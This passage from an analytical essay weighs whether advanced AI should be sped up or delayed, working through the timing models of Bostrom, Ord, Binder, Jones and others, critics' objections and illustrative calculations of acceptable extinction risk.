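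One reader objected that some dangers don't come from human inventions. The timing of an asteroid strike, for example, doesn't depend on human progress, and a more advanced society has a better chance of deflecting the asteroid. Christiano answered that such dangers, together with the arrival of aliens, come to less than 0.01% a year. The reader replied, correctly, that this is not small in context. In a billion-year future, avoiding a 0.01% risk of extinction is worth 100,000 years, far more than the single year gained directly.

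The true figure for natural disasters is probably lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, cited by Greaves and MacAskill, use humanity's survival for over 200,000 years to estimate that natural causes alone would leave us at least another 87,000 years on average. That means a risk of at most about 1 in 87,000 a year. Ending that risk a year earlier would be worth up to 11,500 years on the billion-year assumption. This is an argument for speed, but it works by lowering risk, so an extra 1 in 87,000 chance of an AI catastrophe would cancel the benefit.

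### The future as an area under a curve

*Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* offers a way to check these claims mathematically. Toby Ord draws a graph with time along the bottom. The height of the curve at any moment is the value of everything in the world at that moment, which could mean happiness alone or could include knowledge, art and nature. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, so the value of a change is the difference it makes to that area.

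In Ord's terms, an advancement moves the whole curve to the left, so that science, wealth, laws and morals all reach each stage earlier by the same amount. He thinks a one-year advancement might take effort comparable to everyone alive working for a year. Even a very effective project would more likely gain days.

Whether an advancement does any good depends on what eventually ends the future. For example, a world might have ten years left, with the first year worth 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10, and then be advanced by one year.

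| | Yearly values | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 55 | – |
| Advancement, end date fixed | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 64 | +9 |
| Advancement, end comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 54 | −1 |

If the end date is fixed and the world stays at level 10 once it gets there, skipping a year at level 1 adds a year at level 10. If progress itself brings the end, the end also comes a year sooner, so the year at level 1 is lost and people reach the better years earlier without getting any more of them.

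Let *v*₀ be the value of a year now, *v*ₑ the value of a year at the end, and *t* the length of the advancement. The change in value is about (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *t* if the end date is fixed, and about −*v*₀ × *t* if the end comes earlier by the same amount. Neither formula includes the length of the future. If the example world stays at level 10 for another million years, the advancement still gains 9 units or loses 1, but the value of one percentage point of survival rises from about half a unit in the ten-year world to about 100,000 units.

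Arriving earlier would be worth much more if value kept growing exponentially until a fixed end. If it grew 2% a year, arriving a year earlier would make every later moment 2% better, which could be worth as much as a large cut in extinction risk. The limits to growth that Christiano describes make this hard to believe. Ord also doubts it, and suggests that a civilisation spreading through space might grow with the cube of time. Over a billion years of such growth, arriving a year earlier would increase total value by about four parts in a billion.

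Ord's 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, published by Forethought, gives examples of both kinds of ending. Progress doesn't change when the Sun will burn out, an asteroid will strike or a supervolcano will erupt. Advancing progress would probably bring forward nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources and a civilisation stifled by its own bureaucracy. Ord doesn't say which kind is more likely, and he insists that he isn't arguing against progress. He objects that historians and economists can show that progress has improved people's lives, but can't determine from this evidence whether it also brings the end closer. Economists often leave this question out of their models by assuming that the future is infinite.

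Advanced AI could lead to either kind of ending. If it goes well and humanity spreads to other stars, the end probably depends on how long the stars last. If it kills everyone soon after it arrives, getting it a year sooner means everyone dies a year sooner. The inequality in the first section leaves out this loss. Suppose again that the chance of a good outcome is one half and that a year after it is worth ten years now, and suppose that the only other outcome is catastrophe. Getting AI a month sooner then has an expected gain of four and a half months of the present world's wellbeing, minus half a month for the time people would have had before the catastrophe, which leaves a net gain of four months.

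Bringing AI forward by a month also doesn't automatically bring forward other kinds of progress, such as courts, treaties and defences against new weapons. Ord points out that if advancing all progress turned out to be bad, but advancing some parts of it was good, then advancing the remaining parts would be even worse. A defender of speed has to say whether AI is one of the parts that are good to advance.

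### A critic's doubts about the model

In an online discussion of Ord's result, one commenter defended it with a simple model in which the world jumps instantly from one level to a higher one. A critic replied that no real project could cause such a jump. Even a society that speeds up has to live through the levels in between, and the critic thinks the commenter's model underrates faster progress by leaving out the value of this transition. The objection also applies to Ord's own model, which contains a jump too. Ord acknowledges that this is a simplification, but says removing it would make little difference.

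In the ten-year example, removing it makes the result slightly worse. Suppose the world passes through levels 1 and 2 in one year instead of two, making that year worth 1.5, and then continues through levels 3, 4 and the rest. If the end comes a year sooner, the total is 53.5, a loss of 1.5 instead of 1, because half of the lost time is at level 2.

The critic also thinks that hardly anything people do today will still affect expected welfare in a few centuries. This doubt is harder to dismiss, because a one-year lead in AI could disappear if, say, a later shortage of power stations held everyone up until the same date either way. Ord has a formula for such temporary advancements. If the lead in the example lasts only until the world reaches level 6, the yearly values are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The total gain is 5, and the end comes at the same time as it would have without the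 lead.

So a lead that fades still does some good, and it avoids the loss that comes with an earlier end, but it does nothing for anyone born after it has faded. If all leads in technology fade, the argument for speed depends on what happens in the next few generations, not in the billions of years after them.

Extinction is an exception, since its effects can't fade. The critic answers that people today can barely change the risk of extinction, and that the chance of it happening in the next ten years is only about 1 in 10 million. Someone who accepts this figure has little reason to fear that rushing AI will cause extinction, but few people who work on AI risk would accept it.

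### Galaxies that pass out of reach

On the impersonal view, the expansion of the universe is another reason to hurry. Distant galaxies are receding ever faster, and a ship that sets out too late can never reach them. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives about 16.6 billion light-years as the furthest distance that anything leaving today could cover, even at the speed of light. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe.

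Each year of delay shortens this range of 16.6 billion light-years by one light-year, the distance light would have covered in that time. Because a sphere's volume shrinks, proportionally, three times as fast as its radius, a year's delay puts about one part in 5.5 billion of the affectable universe permanently out of reach. Slower ships would lose the same fraction, because they would lose less distance each year from a proportionally smaller range.

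The region contains billions of galaxies, so the annual loss is probably at least one galaxy. Even so, by the same arithmetic, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 55 million years. The loss of galaxies would still matter if some objections to Bostrom's figures are right. Ord mentions a proposal that an advanced civilisation might gather resources early and use them much later, when it can get more out of the same energy. Such a civilisation wouldn't lose a year of happy lives for every year it started late, but it would still lose the galaxies it could no longer reach.

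### If AI successors count too

In 2025 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett challenged the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that an AI catastrophe would mean losing nearly everything. His EA Forum post developed an argument from his earlier post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He says an asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation behind, whereas AI systems that killed or replaced humanity could go on to build their own. If those systems were conscious, or had preferences that matter morally, the future could still contain an enormous amount of value.

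Barnett thinks an impartial utilitarian has no reason to prefer human descendants simply because they are human. He compares AI replacing humans to each human generation dying and being replaced by the next. He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, and he cares about them. But he argues that the usual argument for delay relies on the loss of the whole future, and that its supporters seldom show that AI would cause such a loss.

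Someone who holds the impersonal view can't simply leave out AI minds. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines, and the people in his larger estimate are all simulated. Greaves and MacAskill also count non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to that of humans. On these definitions, a takeover by happy, conscious AIs might not be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed everyone now alive.

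Critics answered that the AIs might not be conscious, or might fill the universe with things that nobody values. One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* says that the type of beings created could matter much more than their number. Barnett accepts that unconscious or suffering AIs would support a utilitarian case for delay. But he thinks there is so little evidence about what future AIs will be like that people should suspend judgement.

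His argument weakens the case for caution less than it might seem. Suppose a future run by AIs would be worth 90% as much as one in which humanity survives. A takeover would then lose a tenth of the future's value instead of all of it. In a billion-year future, getting advanced AI a year sooner would justify an added takeover risk of about 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a billion. Even if the AI future were worth 99% as much, the acceptable added risk would be only 1 in 10 million.

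Getting advanced AI sooner is better only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value or the AI future is better. Not knowing their value doesn't establish either condition. If anything, it makes information more valuable, since one successor might fill the galaxy with happy minds and another with machinery that feels nothing. Waiting ten years to learn which is likely gives up a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. Barnett objects that delay is not neutral, because it could lock in human values that are worse than the values AIs would otherwise have had. That could be true, but he has no more evidence for it than his opponents have for the opposite.

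### If the danger never ends

Everything so far has assumed that if humanity survives the arrival of AI, it can expect a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose doubts about an intelligence explosion came up in the previous section, points out that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief that existential risk is high, because a species that faces a high risk in every century doesn't last long.

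If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Removing the risk completely for this century would raise the average to five. The gain would still be one century if the constant risk were 2% or 50%, because the same risk returns when the safe century ends.

On the 20% assumption, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds only five years to humanity's expected future. That justifies five or six years of delay, compared with Bostrom's 10 million, so the case for speed looks much stronger than under his assumptions. But present welfare looks more important too, because the ten years before an intelligence explosion would be a noticeable part of the few centuries humanity could expect to have left.

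The expected future is long again if the risk falls sharply after this century. If the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century, humanity can expect about 8,000 more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 10,000 years. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a drop.

Large estimates of the number of future people depend on the risk of extinction eventually falling to almost nothing, even when this assumption is unstated. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper considers a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts for a billion years, which with ten billion lives a century gives an expected 100 trillion lives. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, the chance of lasting that long would be a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros. Anyone who puts the chance at 0.1%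 must therefore also give at least about a 0.1% chance to the risk falling to almost nothing.

An intelligence explosion is one of the few events that might bring this about. Advanced AI could help people detect new diseases before they spread, keep the peace between states, and settle so many planets that no single disaster could reach them all. It could also make weapons easier to build and leave humanity in permanent danger. In that case, the future after the explosion would be better than the present but probably short.

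If an intelligence explosion would end existential risk, the case for speed is much stronger than one based on how many future lives are lost with each second of delay. A 20% risk per century is about 0.22% a year. If a million years of safety would follow, avoiding one year of that risk adds about 2,200 years to the expected future. But this argument only works for risks that accumulate over time, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war. If most of the 20% is the chance that the explosion itself goes wrong, reaching it a year sooner doesn't avoid that risk, and rushing could increase it.

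## What earlier arrival is worth to people alive today

The case for getting advanced AI sooner is much stronger on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, than on an impersonal view, which also counts future people. A year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of a very long future, but someone who is 75 and has cancer may have only a year left.

One argument for speed is that it could get cures and longer lives to people alive today before they die. This argument can't show that their wellbeing matters less than speed, because it treats speed only as a way to improve their wellbeing.

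### What changes when only existing people count

In the last section of "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom considers the view that only existing people count. On this view, the harm of extinction is that each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average. He calls this a large disaster, but roughly as large as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who holds this view should treat existential risk as very important but not put it above everything else, and should work or give wherever they could do the most good.

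The answer changes if some people now alive could live long enough to share in a vast future. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. Even a 1% chance could be worth a great deal to them if extra years and greater mental powers stay valuable no matter how much a person already has. He admitted that money doesn't work like that, since Bill Gates doesn't seem to have dramatically greater wellbeing than many people of modest means.

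If longer life does stay valuable, both humanity and the people alive now must survive until the benefits arrive. Those people therefore have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom concludes that someone who counts only existing people has to balance speed and safety rather than always put safety first.

The view leaves out people born later because a faster path to advanced AI would make none of them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. Almost any large change in what people do affects which sperm fertilises which egg, so different people would be born on a faster path than on a slower one.

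The journalist Kelsey Piper made an everyday version of the argument in a 2023 blog post, "The costs of caution". If AI systems can do the research that scientists now do, delaying those systems also delays the cures they would find.

Bostrom's 2026 paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If a successful launch of advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, then on this view, by a rough calculation, getting it a year sooner justifies up to about a 0.7% added risk of killing everyone. On the impersonal view, with a billion-year future, the limit was about one in a billion.

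The same reasoning also makes malaria nets more valuable. A child who dies this year misses the longer life that advanced AI might bring, just like someone who dies the day before it arrives. If she would have an even chance of living another 1,400 years, saving her adds about 700 expected years instead of about 60. Bringing advanced AI forward by a day does roughly as much good as preventing 170,000 deaths in the meantime. People have to be alive to receive a large future benefit, so the prospect of one is no reason to neglect their health now.

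### Now or never

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but the untreated disease eventually will. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the surgery is today, how fast surgeons are improving, and how long and how well the patient would live afterwards.

His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligent AI today or never to launch it. Without it, he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, and someone who faced it every year would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases people's expected remaining life when

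(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%.

The figure is high because 1,400 years is so long. If people had 60 years left to live with advanced AI and 40 without it, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year now.

People can delay advanced AI instead of having to choose between today and never. A patient who would accept a 50% chance of dying in surgery if the only alternative were no surgery would still wait a month for a surgeon whose patients have a 10% chance of dying. The 97% figure is therefore not a level of risk at which people should go ahead, and Bostrom told a reader that calling it "acceptable" would be highly misleading.

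### How long to wait

In the timing model, people can launch whenever they like, and launching gets safer while they wait. Bostrom gives the best wait, in years, as

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. Safety work lowers the risk at rate *r*, which is unrelated to the *r* in earlier sections. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

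The formula comes from asking whether it is worth waiting a little longer. At first, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, and each of them loses a 1 − *p*₀ chance of the long life. In return, the risk for everyone else falls by about *r* × *p*₀. People also get to live that year, which is worth about 0.07% of a 1,400-year life. They should launch once the losses from waiting another year would exceed the gains.

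Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, so *r* is about 0.105. The table shows losses and gains at the start of the wait, as shares of the long life.

| Risk if launched today | Cost of waiting, per year | Gain from waiting, per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.6% | None |
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 9.4 years |

On these figures, the best plan for people alive today is to wait until the risk of advanced AI killing them all has fallen to about 18.6%, whatever it was to begin with, and then accept the remaining risk.

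The 0.7-year wait hardly matters, because it adds less than a year to an expected remaining life of 1,120 years. With a 50% risk, a longer wait raises the expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910, even though about a fifth of the people now alive would die during it.

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 90% a year, a wait of 1.7 years is enough. If it falls by only 1% a year, people might as well launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. A reader who rebuilt the model found a mistake in Bostrom's table of such cases. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a best wait of 14 years, but the formula gives about 31.

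### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. With safety still improving by 10% a year, the best waits in his tables are as follows.

| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years lose 3% of their value annually | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
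| Same discount, and life is twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years |
| Same again, and people dislike gambling with their lives | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years makes the long life much less valuable. At 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, while an average of 40 years is worth 18, so the long life is less than twice as good as the short one instead of 35 times as good. In the choice between getting advanced AI now and never getting it, the highest acceptable risk is 97% if people care as much about a year in the 31st century as about next year, but about 44% if they discount at 3%.

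A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a 50% risk, it would be best to wait about three and a half years even if life afterwards were infinitely good. A better life afterwards also makes it more important to reach it, and waiting improves the chance of that. Bostrom also finds that discounting can favor either waiting or launching sooner. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatient people have a reason to want it sooner.

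Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a formula from health economics, under which twice as much life is worth only about 1.67 times as much. Someone this cautious would take the bet only if the chance of winning were at least 60%. Accounting for this caution lengthens the optimal waits for advanced AI, though not by much.

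### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Nobody can launch a superintelligent AI yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time until a working system exists and any pause before it is widely used. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them.

In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months and 25% a year for the year after that. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on. At these rates, a pause of about 16 months cuts the risk nearly in half, and each further year of waiting reduces it much less.

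Suppose a working system is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and safety work cuts this risk by 10% a year until the system arrives. The best pause before launch is then less than four months. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause is about 16 months. But if people could also choose when the system arrives, the best plan with a 20% risk would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": have the system immediately, pause for about 16 months and then launch.

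This result directly favours acceleration, but it depends on people pausing and on a burst of safety progress whose size he assumes. If companies skipped the five years of safety work and launched as soon as the system worked, the risk would be 20% instead of about 12%. If they paused before launching, it would be about 10%.

Bostrom thinks the arrival date may be hard to change much, and that a small change in the length of the pause would probably matter more than an equal change in the arrival date. On his analysis, then, someone with money or influence may do more for living people by making a well-timed pause possible than by speeding up the work before it, although he lists many ways a pause could backfire.

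A fixed launch date may not be the best plan. Bostrom also considers safety tests that a dangerous system often fails, so people can launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one of his examples, testing brings the average launch forward by about two years. In another, it delays the launch by a year and a half and cuts the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%.

### How many people die during the wait

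All these waits are based on the assumption that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Bostrom gets this figure by dividing one by 40, the average number of years people have left. That would be correct if the risk of dying were the same at every age, but most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only 0.76% of people a year.

The difference affects the timing but not the choice between now and never, which depends only on the average of 40 years. The loss from waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. A rough recalculation, not Bostrom's own, replaces 2.5% with 0.76% in his basic formula. With a 20% risk today, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years. With a 50% risk, it rises from about 9 years to 20. With a 5% risk, it is still best to launch at once.

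The new waits are somewhat too long, because a group's death rate rises as its members age. If the rate climbs steadily from 0.76% to 0.9% over ten years, the best wait with a 20% risk is just under ten years.

If people launch advanced AI today, each has a 20% chance of being killed. If they wait ten years, about 8% die of other causes first, and the launch then has a risk of about 7%, so each person's chance of missing the long life AI could bring is about 14%. If 2.5% of people died each year, more than a fifth would die before the launch. Waiting ten years would then make no sense, because those deaths alone would exceed the 20% risk of launching today.

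During a ten-year wait, about 650 million people would still die, each of whom might have lived for centuries. The correction also matters less if people discount the future, though it still makes the case for waiting stronger than in Bostrom's tables. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, it lengthens the best wait from nothing to a little over two years at a 20% risk, and from about 7 years to 11 at a 50% risk.

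Bostrom also simplifies by assuming that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds, but a fixed delay before treatments reach patients would barely change the best time to launch. With a 20% risk and a ten-year delay, his basic model would give a best wait of nine months instead of eight.

Medicine that arrives before advanced AI matters much more, because people then lose less by waiting for AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even if advanced AI isn't launched. It might then be best to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be very low and most people now alive would still be alive to benefit. In reply to a reader, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile.

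Better health now therefore partly substitutes for speed. A heart drug that keeps someone alive ten years longer gives them ten more years to wait for a safer launch. One reader complained that Bostrom treats such medical progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Another correctly replied that he does model it, but the first reader is right that he gives no probability for it.

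### Who gains and who takes the risk

An 80-year-old with a failing heart has little to lose from an early launch of advanced AI, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds of a good outcome. People who are poor or in pain may also accept more risk for a chance of a much better life. Bostrom combines these points with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. He argues that giving priority to the worst-off makes the best wait shorter, because many of them would do better with an early launch.

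His argument depends on what it means to be badly off. If it means having few years left, the old get priority and the case for speed is stronger. If it means missing a normal lifespan of about 70 years, the young get priority. An early launch might kill them before they have lived the years the old have already had, so it is best to wait significantly longer.

Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view, his name for the idea that 70 years or so of life is enough. He thinks life after 70 can seem less valuable only because illness, pain and loneliness so often spoil it. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that a 90th year matters as much as a 20th when society has to decide which one to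 put at risk.

Giving priority to the worst off is also a reason to help them directly. Malaria nets go to some of the world's poorest families and protect them this year. An early launch helps those families only if its benefits reach them, and the models are built on the assumption that everyone gets the longer life.

One reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years. Average remaining life would then rise by less than five hours, and even a 1 in 50,000 risk of killing everyone would be too high. In a less extreme case, where half of humanity got them, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would still be 94%. But the other half would face the same risk and gain nothing. The slow spread of HIV drugs suggests that many of them would be poor, and in that case prioritarianism would count against hurrying.

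Living people could also suffer something worse than death. Another reader pointed out that Bostrom compares ordinary life, a much longer life and extinction, but leaves out a future in which whoever controls the AI keeps everyone else in permanent servitude. In that future, life-extending medicine could prolong people's suffering.

If one failed launch in ten gave people 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 88%. If half of all failures ended that way, it would fall to 65%. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but leaving them out of the model means assigning them zero probability.

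### Caring about people who are not yet born

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out much of what living people care about. Häggström cares about future generations, for example, but the model counts only the lifespans and wellbeing of people alive today. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks it elitist that Bostrom's paper never mentions asking for their consent.

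Häggström is also suspicious of how the paper frames its conclusions. Bostrom says that he takes only one moral perspective and that his results don't by themselves support any policy. Häggström calls this a kind of deniability clause, which lets a reckless conclusion circulate without anyone having to defend it. This is not an objection to the calculations, but it has some force, since the abstract compares superintelligence to risky surgery without adding that the comparison depends on ignoring future generations.

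Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. This argument works for relatives who are alive at the same time, but it leaves out grandchildren who haven't been born and the wish that humanity should continue.

A critic in the online discussion went further, arguing that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If people in 1900 had taken such a gamble and lost, nobody alive today would exist. On a strict person-affecting view, our absence would not have counted against the gamble.

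Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible one. He added that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much more to foreigners living today. The critic answered that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would think it terrible if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

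A defender of the paper argued that most people care mainly about themselves and their living families, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. The defender also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked about extinction in the most straightforward way did not find it uniquely bad. A commenter wrote that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. Someone else replied that many readers fear a catastrophe because it would kill those same parents.

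People can care far more about their living parents than about distant descendants and still care somewhat whether there will be any descendants. The reader who found the mistake in Bostrom's table also calculated the best wait for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from eight months to 11 years, and their expected remaining life would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008. After 11 years, the risk would be about 6%.

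## How the speed of development changes the risk

In the inequality from the first section, *r* is the amount by which haste lowers the chance of a good outcome. If haste raises that chance instead, *r* is negative and the case for speed becomes much stronger. Economists and philosophers have built models that give each result, and the models differ mainly in their assumptions about the source of the danger.

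### A rule for when to stop waiting

Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, compares the danger of launching advanced AI too early with the danger of waiting. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity in the meantime. In the model, a successful launch ends these background risks.

Let *q* be the chance that a launch goes well, *S* the chance that humanity survives long enough to attempt it, and *b* the background risk per year. The chance of a good future is *S* × *q*. Since *S* shrinks by a fraction *b* each year,

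d(*Sq*)/d*t* = *S* × (d*q*/d*t* − *bq*)

Waiting therefore helps as long as (d*q*/d*t*)/*q* > *b*.

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the background risk for that year. For example, if a year of safety work would raise the chance from 80% to 81%, the proportional gain is 1.25%, so the year is worth waiting if the background risk is below 1.25%.

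For someone who counts all future people, *b* is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes contribute less than 1 in 870,000 a year. This limit is lower than the 1 in 87,000 given earlier because it uses more evidence than the survival of our own species. People probably create much larger risks. Toby Ord's rough personal estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) put the total risk over the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI. That leaves about 7% a century, or 0.07% a year, for everything else.

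For someone who counts only people alive today, *b* is the share of them who die each year, about 0.76%. The table shows what follows if a launch today would carry a 20% risk and safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year.

| Who counts, and what threatens them | Background risk per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future people, natural disasters only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 93 years |
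| All future people, all causes except AI | 0.07% | 0.7% | 33 years |
| People alive today, ordinary deaths | 0.76% | 6.7% | 10 years |

The threshold for existing people is about ten times higher than for all future people, and the wait is about 20 years shorter. But even the last row supports a ten-year wait, which is close to the corrected result from Bostrom's timing formula.

One forum commenter objected to the high bar, arguing that a society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every time it could save a year would probably be extinct within a century. Another replied that launching superintelligence is a one-time gamble, so the risks don't accumulate. The reply is right if a good launch ends the danger, which Binder's rule also assumes.

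### How much risk wealth and longer lives would justify

Binder's rule treats all successful launches as equally good, so it can't show how much risk a particular benefit is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. He imagines a planner who can run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1%, and he chose a growth rate five times the usual American one to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

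He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times an average person's annual consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything. The planner should therefore continue with AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of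 1%, the planner never turns it on for either value of γ.

In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality either stays the same or falls by half. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that Jones's planner would accept.

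| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, even infinite wealth adds little to the value of life. In Jones's units, a year of life today is worth 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway. But extra years of life don't lose value in this way, and Jones points out that mortality and extinction risk are measured in the same units. Cures and longer lives therefore justify far more risk than wealth does, at least for people who are already fairly comfortable. Jones expects people in poor countries to accept larger gambles for higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

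Jones also tries giving the future more weight. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If mortality halves, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that people who count all future generations should be very cautious. The figure is high partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, which means lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, the number of births is fixed, and doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

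The other reason is that Jones's planner must either adopt AI at today's risk or never adopt it, as in Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until nobody can make AI any safer, and only then apply calculations like his. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets the planner pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the original table of pauses. In the corrected results, some pause is best in cases where the original table had none.

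In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that sum would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending worked. An earlier draft compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

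In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP on AI safety is justified even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, and some scenarios justify more than 20% of GDP (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). So even someone who cares only about people alive today, and wants AI soon for their sake, has strong reason to want far more spent on safety.

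### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Jones's planner can refuse to use AI and face no risk of extinction. The real world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can engineer viruses, so stopping development would not make it safe. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* starts from this objection.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through each level of technology once, so faster development means less time at each level. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous stage carries a 0.5% risk each year. The total risk is about 22% if the stage lasts 50 years and about 12% if it lasts 25. With faster development, the risk may still climb more steeply at first, and people living through it may think things are getting worse.

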